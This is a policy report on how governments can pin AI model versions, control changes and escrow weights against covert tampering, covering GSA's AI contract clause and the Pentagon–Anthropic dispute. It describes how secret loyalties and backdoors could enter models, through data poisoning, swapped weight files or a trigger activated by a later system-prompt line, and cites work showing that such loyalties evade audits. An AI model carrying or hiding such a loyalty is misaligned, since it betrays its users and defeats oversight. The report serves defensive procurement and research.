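# Version pinning, change control and weight escrow in government AI contracts

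## How an approved AI model can change, and how a secret loyalty could enter it

Version pinning, change control and weight escrow are contract measures for customers who buy an AI model that the supplier can later alter. These customers increasingly include governments. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. An agency normally tests a model before its staff rely on it, or trusts someone else's tests, and the results describe the version tested. The supplier then keeps revising the model, usually to try to improve it. A revision that nobody at the agency has reviewed might make the model worse at its job or introduce a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve a particular person or group against its users' interests.

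### What a government receives

An AI product that an agency buys under one name has several parts. The central part is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's input, such as to answer briefly or to avoid legal advice. Filters, often small models themselves, block some inputs and outputs. Many products also use retrieval, which searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, so that an assistant can answer from last week's regulations, for example. Serving software connects these parts, loads the weights, runs the calculations and fixes settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

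Agencies seldom get any of this as files. They mostly use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers and which staff reach over a network, often with a reseller in between. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued a memo titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo is about political bias and does not bind national security systems, but its list of things an agency may ask about includes system prompts, content filters, and any prompts, filters or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) that a reseller has added. OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding the weights. In a footnote, it also suggests that they consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI components. These disclosures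 give an agency only a description of the product, which can go out of date.

### What changes while the name stays the same

All of these parts can change while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI repeatedly changed the weights of GPT-4o, once the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in the model's first year. Each involved new post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from bulk text. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI had expected the update to have a subtle effect and had not proactively announced it.

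OpenAI has continued to update models without renaming them. According to its *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant each received an update under the old name between February and May 2026, and 9to5Mac, in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again*, reported a further one to GPT-5.5 Instant. For the February, March and May updates, OpenAI described the new tone and layout but did not say whether it had retrained the model or rewritten its instructions. Other entries describe changes outside the weights. On 22 January, OpenAI changed a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. That month it also reduced how long its reasoning model spent thinking and lowered one setting by mistake, which it restored more than three weeks later. Most of the entries concern ChatGPT, and a government contract may follow a different schedule,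 but the February and May updates also reached the API, the interface through which other organisations' software calls the model.

A case from the rival company Anthropic shows how much can happen without any change to the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces complaints about its coding assistant to three causes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort.
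- On 26 March it shipped an efficiency measure with a bug that, in sessions left idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt capping the length of answers, which in one later test cost 3% in performance.

Users noticed that the assistant had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problem in its own use and tests, and the bug had passed human and automated code review. These were unintentional mistakes, and someone who wanted a change to go unnoticed would presumably take more care.

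### Pinning, change control and escrow

Version pinning is a commitment to keep serving one identified version of a model until the customer agrees to change it. Suppliers of hosted models already offer something close to this with snapshots, which are fixed versions that a customer can request by name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes them as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model", and Anthropic's developer documentation states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. However, pinning a model does not prevent changes to the rest of a product that uses it. During the Claude Code episode in March and April 2026, people using the coding assistant got the changes under unchanged model names, while software that called the same models directly through the API was unaffected.

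Change control requires the supplier to announce a change, and someone to assess and approve it, before it takes effect. It usually includes re-review, in which the customer or an outside tester examines the changed system before it replaces the approved one. Pinning keeps a version fixed, and change control governs how the customer moves to the next one. Change control depends on the supplier knowing about the change and reporting it.

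Escrow is the deposit of code or weights with a neutral third party, who releases them only on agreed conditions. The typical condition is the supplier's insolvency, and the usual purpose is to let the customer keep running the product after the supplier stops doing so. To help guard against a secret loyalty, the deposit would instead have to serve as a reference copy that an investigator could compare with the version now running.

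### What a hash can establish

Names are a weak way to identify a version, as GPT-4o showed, and a hash is much stronger. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the file, even to one weight among hundreds of billions, gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, and no publicly known method can construct a second file to match a given hash.

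An agency that recorded the hash of the approved weights in March could have it recomputed in June. If the two hashes match, the file is bit-for-bit identical. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such checks, along with signed records of each stage of development, to guard against what they call model swap attacks, in which an intruder trains a compromised model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate file with it.

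Hashing treats the weights as a string of bits and does not run the model, so it gives no information about how the model behaves and cannot reveal a secret loyalty. If the loyalty was present when the first hash was computed, a later match confirms that it is still there. A mismatch also gives little information about safety, since saving the same weights at lower numerical precision changes the hash. The check also requires someone to compute the hash from the file that is actually in use. The customer of a hosted model does not have that file and must rely on the string of characters that the supplier reports.

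### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (April 2025), the main early source on the threat, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It treats secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor. An AI system with such a loyalty appears to serve a company, an army or a ministry but actually serves its leader.

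*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines the term more tightly: a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without operators, auditors and users knowing. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty because nobody intended the behavior, though a model with a secret loyalty would look much the same from the outside.

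Kwon and colleagues also distinguish loyalties by how often they become active and how much the model decides for itself. At the narrow end, a trigger (an input or circumstance that activates hidden behaviour) leads to one fixed action, such as inserting a particular flaw into computer code. At the broad end, the model pursues a hidden goal all the time, with no password needed, as Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes. Definitions of secret loyalty vary. Banerjee's *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025) excludes a model that merely drops its safeguards when given a password, and Banerjee and Aarne classify trigger phrases as "basic backdoors".

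A buyer should worry about the narrow kind, whatever it is called, because researchers have built it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained openly available models to favour one politician, and auditors who saw only the outputs could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Auditors who knew whom the model served did somewhat better, but still missed the loyalty most of the time. The broad kind is more speculative. In October 2025 Banerjee argued that an attacker would gain nothing by planting a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a leading model of that year, and would wait until AI systems could, for example, pass the loyalty on to their successors. By May 2026, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expected a serious risk "probably within a few years", because every leading company was racing to automate AI research.

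### Who could implant one

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a conference version of the research agenda, lists hostile states and AI company executives among the possible principals. The person who implants the loyalty may be someone else, and what a contract can achieve depends heavily on who that person is.

Company leaders can insert a secret loyalty most easily. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review meant to catch them. A duty to notify the customer is of little use when the attacker is an executive, because the people who would write the notice report to the attacker.

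An engineer or researcher with access to the training data could add a secret loyalty without the company's knowledge. The company may then report the next update promptly and in good faith, but wrongly describe it as routine. An outside intruder, most plausibly a foreign intelligence service, may change the model without the company noticing, so the company reports nothing. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. Banerjee ranks company leaders and states together as the most likely, and expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated, which would make it harder to separate intruders from employees.

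### Three entry points

A loyalty can be in the model before the agency approves it. The cheapest method is to plant text on public websites and wait for a developer to collect it as training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights. They also describe a real case from 2025, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on that text, which let users get around the model's safeguards. Attackers who plant text cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters, and it is unclear whether they could instil something as complex as a broad loyalty. Adding a loyalty during post-training allows more precision but mostly requires an insider. If the loyalty is already there at approval, pinning keeps the compromised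 version in service, change control has no change to examine, and the escrow agent holds a copy of the compromised model.

A secret loyalty can also arrive in a later update to the weights. An attacker could poison the data for the next round of post-training, or replace the stored file that a model ID points to. Banerjee thought the swap would be difficult and likely to be caught, and guessed that an insider would do better to give the compromised model some new ability so that colleagues would choose to release it. The agency would then welcome the compromised model as an upgrade.

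Banerjee expects inserting a loyalty late in training to work best, because one inserted in month nine of a year's training has to survive only the last three months. Developers complicate this by continuing to train their models after release. Pinning a model version would keep out a loyalty introduced in a later update, but it would also prevent the retraining that might have gradually removed one already in the model.

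A secret loyalty's remaining way in is through the components around the weights (the system prompt, retrieval store, tools and filters). Banerjee finds a disloyal instruction in plain text implausible, because other employees could read it, and notes that a coded instruction would work only on a model trained to understand the code. This suggests a two-step attack in which someone trains the response into the weights before approval, and months later someone adds an innocent-looking line to the system prompt that activates it. The hash of the weights would match throughout. Filters are also vulnerable. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples put a backdoor into a safety filter.

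### From version A to version B

Suppose a benefits agency buys a hosted assistant through a reseller to help caseworkers summarise files and draft letters. In March it tests version A on 400 questions from its ordinary work, likes the answers and approves the product. In June the supplier switches to version B under the same name, and the contract has no terms on changes.

| What happens in June | What the agency would probably notice | What it would probably miss |
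|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the weights | Letters with a different tone or length; more refusals, or fewer | That the weights changed, and how the model now handles rare subjects |
| The supplier rewrites the system prompt | Much the same signs | Which component caused them, and the new wording |
| The supplier shortens reasoning time | Quicker answers, some of them thinner | Errors in files that no caseworker checks again |
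| Version B has a loyalty that activates only in files about one company | Nothing | The loyalty, and the date on which it arrived |

Conspicuous changes do get noticed. OpenAI recognised the flattery problem within two days of finishing the April 2025 rollout, although its tests had mostly looked good and only a few expert testers had felt that something was off. But everyone who used ChatGPT could see that behaviour, and far fewer people would see the effects of a loyalty that touched only a few files at one agency.

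Repeating the March test in June would not help much either, even if the agency had a reason to do it. If the company in question comes up in one request in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 400 questions drawn at random from ordinary work involves it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^400, or about 4%. With 10,000 questions the chance rises to 63%, but someone would still have to recognise that a summary was slanted. If caseworkers send 5,000 requests a day, a request where the loyalty could affect the answer comes up every two days on average.

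If the agency became suspicious in September, it would have trouble finding out what had happened. Its records might show the product's name and the text of each answer, but not which version produced it. The agency would have no copy of version A to compare with version B, and no right to get version A back. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

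## Notice before a model changes: the US General Services Administration's draft clause

The benefits agency's contract had no terms on changes, so its supplier could switch models in June without telling the agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the US government can buy through, now has a clause meant to prevent this. GSA published a draft of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026 and revised it in June. The final version took effect on 19 October. Suppliers must report some changes and try to give agencies time to test a new model. The clause does not let an agency refuse a change and keep the old model, and the agency will be warned only if the supplier knows what has changed and is willing to report it.

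### From draft to policy

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which GSA did not define. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client briefing, *AI for Government* (2026), reports that GSA planned to add the clause that spring to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of standing contracts, and gave companies two weeks to comment. Companies objected. GSA delayed the rollout and took comments until 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

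GSA published the second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It applied only to large language models that process government data. Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA announced the final version on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.

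GSA issued that version as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own published regulations that it can adopt before completing formal rulemaking. K. Sophie Will reported in FedScoop (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026) that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could add it to existing contracts at their discretion. Its use in new contracts became mandatory on 19 October. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule after another round of comments, and in early October GSA had set no date for that. The clause is therefore in force in December 2026, but its wording may still change.

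### What the supplier has to report

The March draft required a supplier retiring or replacing a model to make a "reasonable effort" to offer the agency the old and new models side by side, for 30 days if the new one was a major version and 15 days if it was a minor one. A supplier that tried and failed would not have broken the contract. Crowell & Moring's briefing left out the "reasonable effort" qualifier. PilieroMazza, another law firm, later presented the "reasonable efforts" standard in the June draft as a relaxation, but the March draft already had it.

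The March draft also gave suppliers seven calendar days to report a change that materially increased bias or weakened the model's safeguards, performance or truthfulness. The report had to describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier had evaluated it and any harm found. The seven days began when the supplier identified the change as harmful, so agency staff might already have been using the new version for months.

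The draft clause required 30 days' advance notice for two other matters. The first was adding or materially altering a service provider, meaning a company that supplies or runs the AI but is not a party to the government's contract. The second was a planned material change to "the requirements in paragraph (e)(1)", which concerns the supplier's list of the AI systems it uses. A new model might count as a change to that list, but the drafting is loose enough that Crowell & Moring read the phrase as referring to privacy protections.

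In June, GSA expanded the advance notice. It defined "material change" and renamed the "change management" terms "Change Notification", as Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Paragraph (i) of the June draft required 30 days' written notice of material changes, according to briefings by Alston & Bird and Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). PilieroMazza lists model updates, substitutions of one provider for another, and changes under FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, among the changes to report. GSA kept the same periods of side-by-side access and the seven-day deadline for reporting a deterioration.

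*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology writer's guide for private buyers, reports that both of those remain in the final clause. Neither Zava's account of the final paragraph (i) nor Will's report mentions the June draft's general 30-day notice. If GSA dropped the notice, an agency's only advance warning of a new version might be the testing period that the supplier must make reasonable efforts to provide.

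Two incidents from the previous section show how the seven-day duty might work for honest mistakes. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within two days of finishing the April 2025 rollout, so it would have had to tell a government customer within about nine days of the rollout's end. Anthropic shipped the bug that made its coding assistant forgetful on 26 March 2026 but could not at first reproduce the problem. The seven days would have started only when the company accepted that something was wrong.

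A secret loyalty is harder to catch this way, because whoever writes the notice may answer to the attacker or not know about the loyalty. A separate term in the March draft required the supplier to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and to preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days. Crowell & Moring noted that FedRAMP gives cloud suppliers one hour. The draft's requirement is probably the most useful reporting duty against an intruder, but it too applies only once the supplier discovers the incident.

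Notices could still help an investigation. In September, the benefits agency in the earlier example could not tell when its model had changed. A file of dated notices, each with a stated purpose, would give investigators a list of versions to examine and statements to check against the supplier's internal records.

### Which changes are material

The final clause requires the supplier to report a "material change that materially increases" bias or causes one of the other listed harms. The supplier is the first to judge whether a change meets that test, so the agency may never learn of changes the supplier considered too small to report.

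A definition based on measured effects works for ordinary faults. If a new version gives worse answers to 5% of questions, a reasonable test will detect it. But the loyalty in the benefits example could affect only one request in 10,000, and the other answers might be as good as before or better. A bias score averaged over a broad set of questions would hardly change. An honest supplier could conclude from version B's results, correctly under this definition, that it had nothing to report.

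The alternative is to treat any change the supplier makes to the weights, system prompt, filters or retrieval store as material, whatever the tests show. For the weights, comparing hashes of the files in use would show whether they had changed. The June draft moved in this direction by including model updates.

Such a rule would produce many more notices. OpenAI and Anthropic revise their products so often that an agency with a dozen AI products could receive more notices than its staff could read. The software industry association BSA asked GSA to revise the change notification requirements. A workable compromise might be a complete log of changes that the agency can consult, with individual notices only for new weights and rewritten standing instructions.

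GSA's March draft did not define the version labels "major" and "minor", although the testing period for one is half as long as for the other. A supplier could also retrain a model, keep its name and argue that it had not replaced the model. That question would arise with OpenAI's 2026 updates to its Instant models, which kept their old names.

Other federal rules also leave much of this judgement to suppliers or to individual contracts. OMB memo M-25-22 (April 2025) covers AI purchasing in general, and M-26-04 (December 2025) covers political bias. FedRAMP has the most developed categories, introduced in its 2025 standard for notifying agencies of significant changes to cloud services.

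| Rule | Kind of change | When the agency hears | Who decides the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | New AI features or components | Before the supplier adds them, with no set number of days | The parties, through the contract |
| M-26-04 | Added AI components | No set deadline | The agency, if it writes the term into the contract |
| FedRAMP: routine recurring | Patches and other regular upkeep | No notice | The supplier |
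| FedRAMP: adaptive | Improvements that need some planning but leave the service's risks much the same | Within 10 business days after completion | The supplier |
| FedRAMP: transformative | Rare changes that alter the service or its risks substantially | 30 business days before, 10 business days before, and again afterwards | The supplier |
| GSA's final clause: replacement | A successor to the current model | A testing period of 30 or 15 days, on reasonable efforts | The supplier, at least at first |
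| GSA's final clause: deterioration | A material increase in bias or loss of safeguards, performance or truthfulness | Within 7 calendar days of identifying it | The supplier, at least at first |

FedRAMP's categories cover the security of a cloud service, such as who can reach the data and how the supplier protects it. A new set of weights on the same servers, behind the same access controls, could plausibly count as an adaptive change, or might even count as routine. If it counted as adaptive, the agency would hear of it afterwards.

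Before 2025, a cloud supplier normally had to get an agency official's approval before making a significant change. FedRAMP's new standard mostly replaced approval with notice, because waiting for approval had delayed improvements, including those to security. It still told suppliers to let agencies opt out of transformative changes where feasible. That could help an agency facing a new model, but only if the supplier had classified the new model as a transformative change.

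### Resellers who cannot see the change

Many agencies buy through a reseller or an integrator, a company that builds a product around someone else's model. Under the March draft, the company that signs with the government (the prime contractor) was responsible for the developer's compliance as well as its own. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that prime contractors cannot see or control how upstream companies develop their models. A reseller cannot report a change it does not know about, and a small one has little chance of getting a leading AI company to promise to notify it. Crowell & Moring expected that contractors would have to renegotiate their agreements with model suppliers.

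The objection is weaker for retirements, because developers announce them. On 30 September 2026, Zava reports, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. When someone else controls the retirement date, GSA's final clause gives a contractor five business days to pass on such a notice and requires it to make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. A reseller following those terms would have told its customers by 7 October, leaving them 54 days. When a developer changes a model without announcing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, a reseller may know no more than the public.

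GSA tried to deal with this in June by assigning duties to companies according to their role. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out the four roles:

- The developer designs and trains the model.
- The system operator hosts and runs it.
- The system integrator adapts it to a particular use, including through system prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails.
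- The service provider delivers the finished product to government users.

Each role had its own flowdown clause, terms that the prime contractor must pass on to its suppliers. This division suits the threat of a secret loyalty well, since different companies may control the weights, the hosting and the standing instructions. An agency would be better off with a promise from the company that can make a change than from a reseller that might never hear of it.

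Contractors would also have to pass the terms on. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that the requirements would reach companies with no part in the prime contract. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, added that some of these companies might not know they were supporting a government contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their weights for anyone to download. This is less of a problem for unapproved changes, because whoever runs an open-weight model has the file, can compute its hash and decides when to replace it. The operator can therefore give the notice without the developer's help.

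GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must now pass the terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. But under the clause, a company is a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. Bruce Andrews, head of external affairs at the chip company Nvidia, had argued for this approach in the company's comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

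That principle makes sense for protecting data, the clause's main purpose, but it works badly against secret loyalties. Suppose a developer gives its weights to a cloud company, which runs them on its own servers for the benefits agency. The developer's staff train version B, yet the developer seems to fall outside the definition because it never touches a case file. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but vetting a company when the contract is signed would do little to reveal what one of its engineers does to a model a year later.

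### Covert changes and foreign control

GSA asked the public about covert changes, but only in connection with foreign ownership or control of a model. One of its questions in June was whether the clause dealt adequately with such ownership or control, where changes could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions without changing the contracting entity". That comes very close to describing a secret loyalty added after approval.

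GSA's March draft proposed to ban foreign AI systems and components outright. The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to maximise the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and free of foreign control. GSA relaxed the final clause so that prime contractors need not pass these requirements down to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models with only their weights published. This distinction has some logic, since outsiders can search published training data for planted text.

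An ownership check could exclude a developer that a hostile government openly controls. But an American company would pass the check even if one of its executives wanted a model to serve them personally, or if a foreign intelligence service had a recruit inside the company.

One line in the March draft came closer to addressing the domestic version of the problem. It required suppliers to hand over, on request, existing documentation of a model's known biases, including "commercial, political, or personal considerations" and "fraudulent/corrupt interests". A secret loyalty planted for an executive would be a corrupt interest on any reading, but whoever planted it would not record it in the company's commercial documentation. The requirement would work better against biases that a company knows about but has not advertised, such as a preference for its own products.

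Crowell & Moring reported that the June draft did not require suppliers to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. Companies had good reason to ask for this protection, because a leaked copy of the weights would let a competitor or a foreign state use the model without paying. But it also prevents an agency from examining the model's internals or comparing two versions of the weights file. GSA could have required a hash of each version without weakening the protection, because a hash would reveal neither the weights nor a trade secret. Depositing the weights with a neutral holder might also be compatible with the protection, depending on who could open the deposit and when.

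### Testing, suspending and refusing

An agency can run its own tests, so it does not have to rely on what the supplier tells it. Under the March draft, an agency could test the system at any time, as deployed and configured for its users, and the supplier had to provide tools for doing so automatically. The final clause keeps this right, but the supplier now only has to make best efforts to provide the tools, according to Zava. Testing the deployed system matters because a separate demonstration copy could have different instructions or weights.

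The March draft would also let agencies keep their test questions secret. BSA objected to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" for judging political bias and wanted GSA to rely on widely available methods. Its concern is reasonable, since a supplier would struggle to fix a failing that nobody explains to it. But unpublished questions are better for detecting a secret loyalty, because an attacker who knew the test could train the model to pass it.

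The period of side-by-side access would make the agency much more likely to see requests where the loyalty might matter. The 400-question test in the benefits example had about a 4% chance of including even one. If the agency instead ran all its real work through both models for 30 days, at 5,000 requests a day, it would collect 150,000 pairs of answers. About 15 would concern the favoured company, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a million. Over 15 days the agency would expect seven or eight, which is still ample.

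Finding those 15 pairs is the hard part, because two versions of a model word almost every answer differently and a simple comparison would flag nearly all 150,000. The agency would need to group the answers by subject, or swap one company's name for another's and see whether the advice changed, and do so for many possible beneficiaries. Zava advises buyers to have their tests ready in advance, since a testing period is of little use without them, and notes that testing tools can also be discontinued. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing service to shut down on 30 November, the day Anthropic was to retire the Claude model.

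It also matters who runs the tests. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who welcomed the final clause but thought it still left some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". Anex-Ries was talking about political pressure on what models say, but the same concern applies to a model that secretly serves a senior official, because the agency responsible for testing it may report to that official.

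If the tests turn up something suspicious, the agency can stop using the model. Under the earlier drafts, it could suspend use until the supplier had dealt with "performance issues" to the agency's satisfaction. The final clause allows suspension "at any time", so an agency no longer has to identify a performance problem. This helps against a hidden loyalty, because the evidence may be thin and the model may be performing very well. A suspension protects the agency from further harm but leaves its staff without the product.

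Neither draft gave the agency a right to refuse a new version and keep the old one, and Will's and Zava's accounts of the final clause describe no such right either. The supplier has to make reasonable efforts to let the agency try version B before retiring version A, but it can retire version A even if the agency dislikes version B. In June, the benefits agency would have to accept version B or go back to writing letters by hand while it looked for another supplier.

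An agency that suspended the product would also need to protect the evidence. The final clause requires contractors to delete government data and custom work when a contract closes, including fine-tuned weights, backups and copies, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information but could destroy the version an investigator most needs. During the contract, the supplier must provide an audit trail that includes which model the system chose for a request, to the extent the system records it. That could help the agency work out which answers to recheck, if the trail identifies versions and not just product names.

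Under the March draft, an agency and a supplier could agree to supplement or revise the terms on model changes in an individual order. The benefits agency could have asked for a fixed version, a hash with every notice and a right to approve updates. The supplier could have refused, or asked for weaker terms than GSA's. The national security memorandum NSPM-11 addresses prior approval of changes for a different group of buyers, who use models for more sensitive work and have more bargaining power than a benefits office.

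## Approval before a model changes: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the rule that followed

A supplier that delivers an AI model to a classified military network may have no way to access it afterwards, which is close to the strictest form of version pinning. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon) went to court in a dispute that was partly about who could change a model deployed this way. The department first warned that Anthropic could tamper with its model, Claude, during a military operation. It later backed away from that claim and argued that it could not trust what the company might build into the model before delivery.

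In June, with the litigation under way, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that requires federal approval before a company materially changes an AI system that national security staff depend on. GSA's clause is weaker because it gives agencies notice but no veto. An approval rule would prevent updates made without the government's knowledge, but it would stop a secret loyalty in a model only if reviewers could find it. The memorandum also requires the military to adopt new models "without delay".

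### The contract dispute

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

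On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, which barred it from the department's national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, one before a trial court in California and one before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

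### What the Pentagon said Anthropic could do

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the department's technical case in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He came closest to describing a secret loyalty when he argued that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

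Much of the remaining evidence concerned Anthropic's attitude. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the operation as the January one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. For Michael, the episode raised doubts about whether the company "would cause their software to stop working", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeal by the news site Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

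### What the California record showed

On the tampering claim, Judge Rita Lin noted in her 27 August decision in the California case that the government had never described any technical means by which Anthropic could disable or affect Claude during an operation. The government also did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company had no such means. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same thing in April, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

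The California court described how a new version reaches the military. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the department then run security tests and their own evaluations, during which Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. If the model passes, it goes into operational use on systems that Anthropic cannot access. The company cannot read staff prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a component that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

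A deployed model's weights also do not change through use, so it cannot drift in the way Michael described. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the tests start again. In effect, the department already had a pinned version and a new review before every change.

This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, which would normally call for caution. But the government did not contradict it, despite having a strong motive, its own engineers and control of the networks in question, and that makes it much more credible. The evidence covers only Anthropic's access. The cloud companies, contractors and military administrators who run the servers can presumably replace a file or rewrite a system prompt, and one of them could be working for someone else. The department could detect a swapped file by checking its hash, which the customer of a hosted model cannot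 do.

Judge Lin treated a "backdoor" as a route by which Anthropic could get into a deployed system, and the evidence on that is clear. The record also leaves open a second kind of backdoor, a hidden response trained into the weights. The trigger could be, for example, a phrase in a foreign news article that an analyst asks Claude to summarise. Cutting off the supplier's network access would not prevent this, since anyone who can get a document in front of the model can deliver the phrase.

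Judge Lin observed that the government had not explained why its own tests would fail to identify drift or hidden biases. The tests compare a model's answers to realistic prompts with the answers of earlier models and of people. There is probably no good explanation for why they would miss drift, since they should catch a fall in quality or a rise in refusals. But the government could have argued that they could easily miss a hidden bias such as a narrow loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger's auditors often did.

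By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It now singled out Anthropic over "trust", arguing that the department could not rely on the company "to ensure the integrity of its models" because it had become hostile in the press and had criticised the department's views on AI. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had no reasonable basis for believing that it would sabotage a model. She cited an email about a new contract that Michael sent on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here". The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer Mythos model.

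The concession undermined the case for singling out Anthropic, but it also means the department runs black boxes from all its suppliers. If hidden biases and backdoors are a serious concern, as the research on secret loyalties suggests, the department should examine every supplier's models for them. That includes models from companies it has never had a dispute with, because an attacker inside a company would have a motive to keep that company on good terms with the Pentagon.

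### The appeals court's answer

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the designation on 25 September by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. The 2018 act is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use, among other effects.

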